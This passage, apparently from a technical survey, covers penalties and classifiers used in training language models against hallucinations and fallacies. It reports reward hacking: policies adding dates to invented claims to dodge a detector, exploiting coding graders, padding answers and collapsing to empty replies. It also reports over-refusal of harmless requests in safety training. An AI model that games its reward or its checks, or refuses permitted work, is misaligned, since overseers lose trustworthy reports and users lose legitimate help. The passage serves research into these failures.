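A trained classifier is normally better than a word count, so the failure is usually more gradual. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how real quality levels off and then declines while the score keeps rising. The same decline appears with DPO and similar methods as the policy moves further from the reference model. The survey also reports that judges that reason in words before giving a score do better than other judges on validation tests, but that this advantage shrinks, and often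 reverses, when a policy trains against them. High accuracy on held-out examples is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will work as a reward.

This curve isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a classifier that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting the highest-scoring one does no harm. The damage comes from errors that favour particular behaviour. A policy can't easily exploit a hallucination classifier that misses one invented claim in ten at random, but if the classifier misses every invented claim that comes with a precise date, the policy can avoid the penalty by adding dates to its invented claims.

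### Frozen copies and retrained classifiers

One defence is to keep the classifier's representation of the text fixed. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trains Gemma-3-12B to deal with its own hallucinations. Probes flag claims that are probably false. The policy then keeps, retracts or corrects each one, and further probes score its response. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, labelled the probes' training data.

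The scoring probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the same text always gets the same score and the policy can raise its reward only by writing something different. If the probes read the policy itself, the score for an unchanged text could drift as training altered the hidden states. The scores from FIPO's head can drift in this way because the head reads the hidden states that its own loss is changing.

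The true error rate fell during training, at least by Gemini's count, with most of the improvement in the first 300 of 360 steps. The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The policy's first drafts contain fewer hallucinations | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text make what follows more accurate | 35 |
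| Corrections and retractions resolve the hallucinations themselves | 13 |

The 10 points are most relevant here because training rewarded the policy for handling errors well, not for avoiding them in the first draft. They are modest evidence that practice in handling errors carries over to ordinary writing. The number of claims per answer barely changed, averaging 63.4 compared with 63.6 originally, so the policy didn't achieve this by claiming less. But Gemini both labelled the training data and counted the remaining errors, so any false claims it can't recognise would be missing from both the labels and the count. Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it, and Prasad and colleagues caution that more training might weaken their defence.

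Freezing the model doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes, but giving the classifier better information can reduce them. In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to judge answers about images and gave it the correct answer to each question. In every round of DPO, the policy generated several new answers, and the classifier selected the most and least reliable as a pair. The team dropped a question if the classifier labelled all of its answers hallucinated, or none. Hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by 50.8% on one benchmark and 79.5% on another.

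Each round gives the policy fresh examples of its own mistakes, but the classifier stays the same. Yu and colleagues recognise that new answers may be unlike any in the classifier's training data. They give less weight to pairs that the policy strongly ranks in the opposite order to the classifier's labels, since those labels may be wrong. This also reduces the weight of difficult pairs whose labels are correct.

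Retraining the classifier on the policy's latest answers addresses the problem more directly. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeated retraining with new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) automates the supply of new examples with a generator trained to write hallucinations that are hard for a detector to catch. When unchecked, the generator learned to earn its reward without writing useful examples. The method therefore checks that the text really contains a hallucination, and any classifier that is improved automatically still needs some outside test of truth like this.

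Another option is to penalise the policy more heavily for moving away from its starting point. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested this on coding tasks where a model had learned to exploit the grader in up to 49.8% of cases. A stronger penalty suppressed the exploits but also prevented most of the useful learning, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

### Whether training damages the model's own confidence

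Some systems use the policy itself as the error detector by measuring its confidence in an answer. This works best if the confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that reward training works against calibration. Suppose one of two answers to a certain kind of question is right 70% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning minimises its loss by giving that answer a probability of 0.7. Reward training pushes the probability towards 1, because a policy earns the most reward by choosing that answer every time. DPO also favours a large gap in probability between the two answers, because its loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

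They then trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same material. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks. AUROC measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 80.6% | 16.3 points |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 80.9% | 13.5 points |
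| DPO | 81.3% | 78.5% | 11.7 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 87.9% | 3.4 points |

The evidence is weak for Xie and colleagues' conclusion that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. Calibration error fell under both methods, which they attribute to higher accuracy, since an overconfident model looks better calibrated if it is right more often. Only DPO lowered the AUROC, and almost all of that drop comes from one benchmark of school maths problems, where it fell from 77.3% to 62.9%. The starting model had also been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much that earlier training had harmed calibration.

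The benefit of supervised fine-tuning is much clearer. The model was set to look up information whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Before fine-tuning, its confidence was usually close to 0 or 1, which made the threshold almost useless. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased lookups only from 25% to 31% of trivia questions. After fine-tuning, the same change increased them from 2% to 84%, so a developer could choose how cautious the system should be. The training data covered the same seven benchmarks and included practice at judging answers, so calibration may improve less on unfamiliar tasks.

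## What happens when the penalty is too strong

Even an accurate classifier can do damage if its score is weighted too heavily. Over-penalisation occurs when a penalty is so strong or so broad that it suppresses correct or useful text along with the error. The model may write worse answers overall. It may also avoid correct text that resembles the error. For example, a model penalised for false causal claims may stop saying that smoking causes lung cancer. Or it may refuse to answer, or give so little detail that it has few chances to make an error.

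### FIPO's lambda sweep

Mouchel and colleagues tried lambda values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At 0.1 the fallacy rate barely improved. Higher values reduced fallacies but lowered the win rate, and the team chose 0.3 as the best balance. They describe this in a few sentences and give no table, so it is unclear how much quality the model lost at 0.6.

Setting lambda to zero gives plain CPO, which had a GPT-4 win rate of 52.5% on Llama-2, compared with 63.5% when lambda was 0.3. The classification term therefore did no overall harm at 0.3, and the model trained at 0.6 could have been worse than FIPO's final version but still better than CPO.

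If the program follows the published formula, going from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the term's effective coefficient only from about 0.035 to 0.07, so it is a little surprising that the change hurt quality. The term may be stronger in the code than in the formula, as it would be if the code used PyTorch's default averaging.

### When most penalised answers are sound

A penalty on the policy's own answers can also apply to sound ones. Suppose 5% of answers contain the error, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of sound answers. It flags 4.5% of all answers correctly and 9.5% wrongly, so about two-thirds of the penalised answers are sound.

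The table applies the same detector to a policy at different error rates. The first row uses the fallacy rate of the fine-tuned Llama-2.

| Answers with the error | Flagged and faulty | Flagged but sound | Sound share of flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.5% | 31.1% | 6.6% | 17% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 92% |

As training succeeds, a growing share of the penalty falls on sound answers, even if the detector gets no worse.

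As with missed errors, false alarms do little harm if they are random. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per flag, a faulty answer still loses $0.9\lambda$ on average and a sound one only $0.1\lambda$.

A strong penalty does harm when false alarms are concentrated in one kind of text. Suppose 19% of all answers contain a sound causal claim, and the detector flags half of these and no other sound answers. Its overall false alarm rate is still 10%, but a sound causal claim now loses $0.5\lambda$ on average. If explaining a cause adds 0.8 points to an answer's reward before the penalty, the policy gains 0.3 points by explaining it when $\lambda = 1$ but loses 0.2 when $\lambda = 2$, so at the higher weight it does better by not discussing causes.

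Fallacy detectors do seem to make errors of this kind, as Singh's apparently did with words such as "therefore" before debiasing.

### Accurate answers that people like less

Several teams have rewarded models for the share of their claims that are correct. A model can raise this share by correcting false claims, but also by making fewer claims or adding safe ones that nobody asked for.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their program splits each answer into claims and checks them against web search results. If $F$ of the $T$ claims are supported, the full reward is

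$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + a\,\log(1+F) + b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats the reference answer}].$$

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. The third adds $b$ if a language model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, which discourages irrelevant answers. The weights are $\lambda$ and $\mu$ in the paper's notation. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, with GPT-4o judging the win rate.

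| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail ($a=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance ($b=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($a=0.01$, $b=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($a=0.1$, $b=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

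With the accuracy reward alone, answers became more accurate and contained more supported claims, but GPT-4o rated them lower. Some of the added facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail made the problem worse, because any correct fact counts towards that reward. Adding the relevance term to the accuracy reward raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

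The team warns that an accuracy reward encourages very short answers, but this ablation doesn't show that. The "+1" in the formula may be the reason, because with it one correct claim scores only 0.5, while ten correct claims score 0.91.

Quality can also fall without reinforcement learning. DPO on pairs chosen for their difference in accuracy raised the supported share to 67.8% but lowered the win rate to 37.8%. The team required the two answers in each pair to be similar in length, so a preference for short answers can't be the whole explanation.

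### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with no partial credit. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and the reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

Suppose six of an answer's ten claims are correct. Adding ten trivially true statements raises the share of correct claims from 0.6 to 0.8. Under the binary reward, the answer scores 0 with or without the padding, and the policy can earn the reward only by correcting or removing the four false claims.

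The team trained Qwen3-8B with each kind of reward. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model to judge open-ended answers.

| Qwen3-8B | Original | Share of correct claims | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

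On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the claim-share reward did less damage, lowering the AlpacaEval score from 41.7 to 38.4.

Shorter answers can be as informative as longer ones. After binary training, Qwen3-8B's biographies contained 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.6 against 8.8), so nearly all of the dropped claims were false.

The binary reward gives full marks to an answer that makes no claims, because it contains nothing to contradict, so the KL penalty has to keep the model from giving such answers. In one ablation with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the model got its reward by giving brief, uninformative answers. A coefficient of 0.003 stopped this. The main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without such a collapse, so the ablation was probably on the 4B model, and a coefficient that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

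On short factual questions, the model learned to say "I don't know". It declined 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. Its correct answers also fell, from about 20.4% to 18.0%, a loss of roughly one in eight. When the prompt required a guess, the model got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the knowledge. Most of its refusals were on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, as was also true of Llama-2 with RAGognizer's head.

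The evidence does not settle whether binary rewards are better than graded ones. Quality still fell when the team turned the claim-share score into a binary reward with a cut-off at 0.5. Their graded baseline also seems to lack the relevance term that worked in the other study, and neither team compared the two remedies directly.

### Refusing harmless requests

Excess refusal is easiest to measure in safety training, because researchers can write harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest and OR-Bench contain such requests.

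*TRACE* (2026) trains models to resist attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The original Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.48% of XSTest's safe prompts. Raising a setting called the penalty radius from 0.01 to 0.2 increased the trained model's refusals of these prompts from 12.15% to 47.52%, but reduced the average success rate of multi-turn attacks only from 31.32% to 23.63%. Refusals rose four to five percentage points for each point by which attack success fell.

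Beyond some strength, increasing a penalty may add no further protection. *BSO* reports a test of safety penalties from 5 to 50 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The best balance was at 30. From 40 upwards, the model avoided more of the text that looked risky, but its answers did not become more harmless.

Across 21 open models, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones ($r = -0.03$).

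| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two findings are compatible. Strengthening the penalty within one method reduces harmful answers but increases refusals, whereas better data or a better method can improve both. Qwen-2.5-7B did better than Llama-3-8B on both measures, so most of Llama's refusals did not make it safer than Qwen. The models are mostly from 2023 to 2025, and the two AI judges agreed much more about refusals than about harmful answers.

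In many excess refusals, the model avoids correct text that resembles the error. Llama-3-8B refused to help with a website about free speech and to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to surface cues that trigger refusal. Training that suppresses unsafe answers more strongly often makes the model also refuse harmless requests that share words with harmful ones. Adding harmless examples to the training data helps, but the refusal rate rose when those examples were less similar to the triggers.

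More precise training targets can reduce excess refusals without weakening the penalty. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on the reasons for declining a request, without the refusal statement itself. These models refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements, even as the safety data grew from 256 to 2,048 examples. *STAR-S* (2026) trains models to reason about safety rules. On Qwen3-14B, including general rules in the rule set cut excess refusals from 18.67% to 14.07%, while the safety score stayed at about 94. Mu and colleagues made refusing a harmless request a named fault in their rule-based rewards.

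Laboratories still struggle with this balance in 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. It found that the larger Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones of the same type, since a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first.

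Developers sometimes accept false alarms on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic. A separate classifier sent these queries to a less capable model. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut diversions by about 85% without retraining Fable 5. If the same broad rules had been a training penalty, the excess caution would have been in the model's own weights and much harder to undo.

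### Choosing the weight by experiment

The simplest way to set lambda is a sweep like FIPO's, which trains one model for each value and measures both error rate and answer quality. This needs several training runs and a set of prompts that is not used in the final evaluation. Mouchel and colleagues list only training and test topics, so they may have chosen a lambda of 0.3 using the same 400 topics on which they report results.

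Small samples make a sweep over lambda hard to interpret. A win rate measured on 400 arguments has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so two neighbouring values of lambda can easily be ranked in the wrong order by chance.

A sweep also fails if the quality measure doesn't detect the damage. With the claim-share reward, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 92.8 to 92.2 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 83.5 to 83.4 on the coding test HumanEval. A developer who checked only maths and code would have missed the 12.5-point fall in its AlpacaEval score. The most useful test is probably a set of correct texts that resemble the error, similar to XSTest for refusals. For a false-cause penalty, this could be questions that need a sound causal explanation.

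### A weight that adjusts during training

A constraint replaces the choice of lambda with a choice of how much error is acceptable. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues alternate between updating the policy and updating lambda:

1. The policy writes a batch of answers and the cost model scores them. A moving average of these scores, $\hat C$, estimates the policy's current cost.
2. With lambda held fixed, the policy's parameters change to increase $(r - \lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$. The division stops the updates from growing as lambda grows. The team adds half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, so its own weight stays the same whatever lambda is.
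3. With the policy held fixed, lambda rises if the average cost is above the limit $d$ and falls if it is below.

The simplest rule for the last step is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda + \alpha\,(\hat C - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose the cost is simply the error rate, the limit is 5%, $\alpha$ is 10 and lambda starts at 1.

| Measured error rate | Change in lambda | New lambda | Penalty's share of the weight, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ |
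|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +1.0 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 10% | +0.5 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 6% | +0.1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 4% | −0.1 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 3% | −0.2 | 2.3 | 70% |

Lambda rises only while the error rate exceeds the limit, but it falls slowly afterwards. The policy can therefore become more cautious than the developer asked for. A larger step size corrects this sooner, but can make lambda swing back and forth. Sun's gated penalty similarly switches off for each pair once the policy ranks that pair correctly.

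The method needs a cost measured on a meaningful scale and a limit that the policy can reach. False alarms can make the limit unreachable. The detector in the earlier example flags 10% of answers even when none contains an error. If the developer limits flagged answers to 5%, the policy cannot meet the limit even by removing every error. Lambda then keeps rising, and the policy can lower the flagged share only by giving up sound text that the detector mistakes for errors. To allow a true error rate of 5%, the developer would have to set the limit at 14%, the share of answers that the detector flags at that rate.

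A limit on the average cost can also allow rare, severe failures. If nine answers each have a cost of −3 and a tenth has a cost of 20, the average is −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a newer method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead.

The constraint alone does not protect quality either, because it limits only the cost and leaves everything else to the reward $r$. If $r$ does not fall when detail is missing, the policy can meet the limit by leaving detail out.

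### Removing conflicting gradients

Another approach keeps lambda fixed and changes how the two losses combine. Each loss has a direction in which it would like to move the shared parameters. Call the preference loss's direction $p$ and the auxiliary loss's direction $q$. They conflict if their dot product is negative, because a step along one then makes the other loss worse. Gradient projection, often called gradient surgery, removes the conflicting part of $q$:

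$$q' = q - \frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,p \qquad \text{if } q\cdot p < 0.$$

If $p = (2, 1)$ and $q = (-2, 1)$, their dot product is −3, and the formula gives $q' = (-0.8, 1.6)$, which is at right angles to $p$. The table shows how much a small step improves each loss, measured by the step's dot product with $p$ and with $q$.

| Step | Progress on the preference loss | Progress on the auxiliary loss |
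|---|---|---|
| $p$ alone | 5 | −3 |
| $p + q$ | 2 | 2 |
| $p + q'$ | 5 | 0.2 |

Projection preserves the preference loss's full progress and stops the auxiliary loss from getting worse, but it removes almost all of the auxiliary loss's own progress. If correcting an error requires giving up some preferred text, as it would where annotators liked a confident false answer, projection removes the pressure to correct that error.

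The program must compute the two gradients separately, which takes extra time and memory. For FIPO the extra memory would be modest, because LoRA trains only 8.3 million parameters. Small batches are a bigger problem, since their gradients are noisy and the dot product can be negative by chance. The guarantee also holds only for small steps along the projected direction, and Adam's rescaling can make the final step conflict with the preference loss again.

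Projection also protects the preference loss, not the quality of the answers. If the preference pairs never penalise vague or irrelevant text, a gradient that makes answers vaguer does not conflict with the preference gradient, so projection leaves it unchanged.
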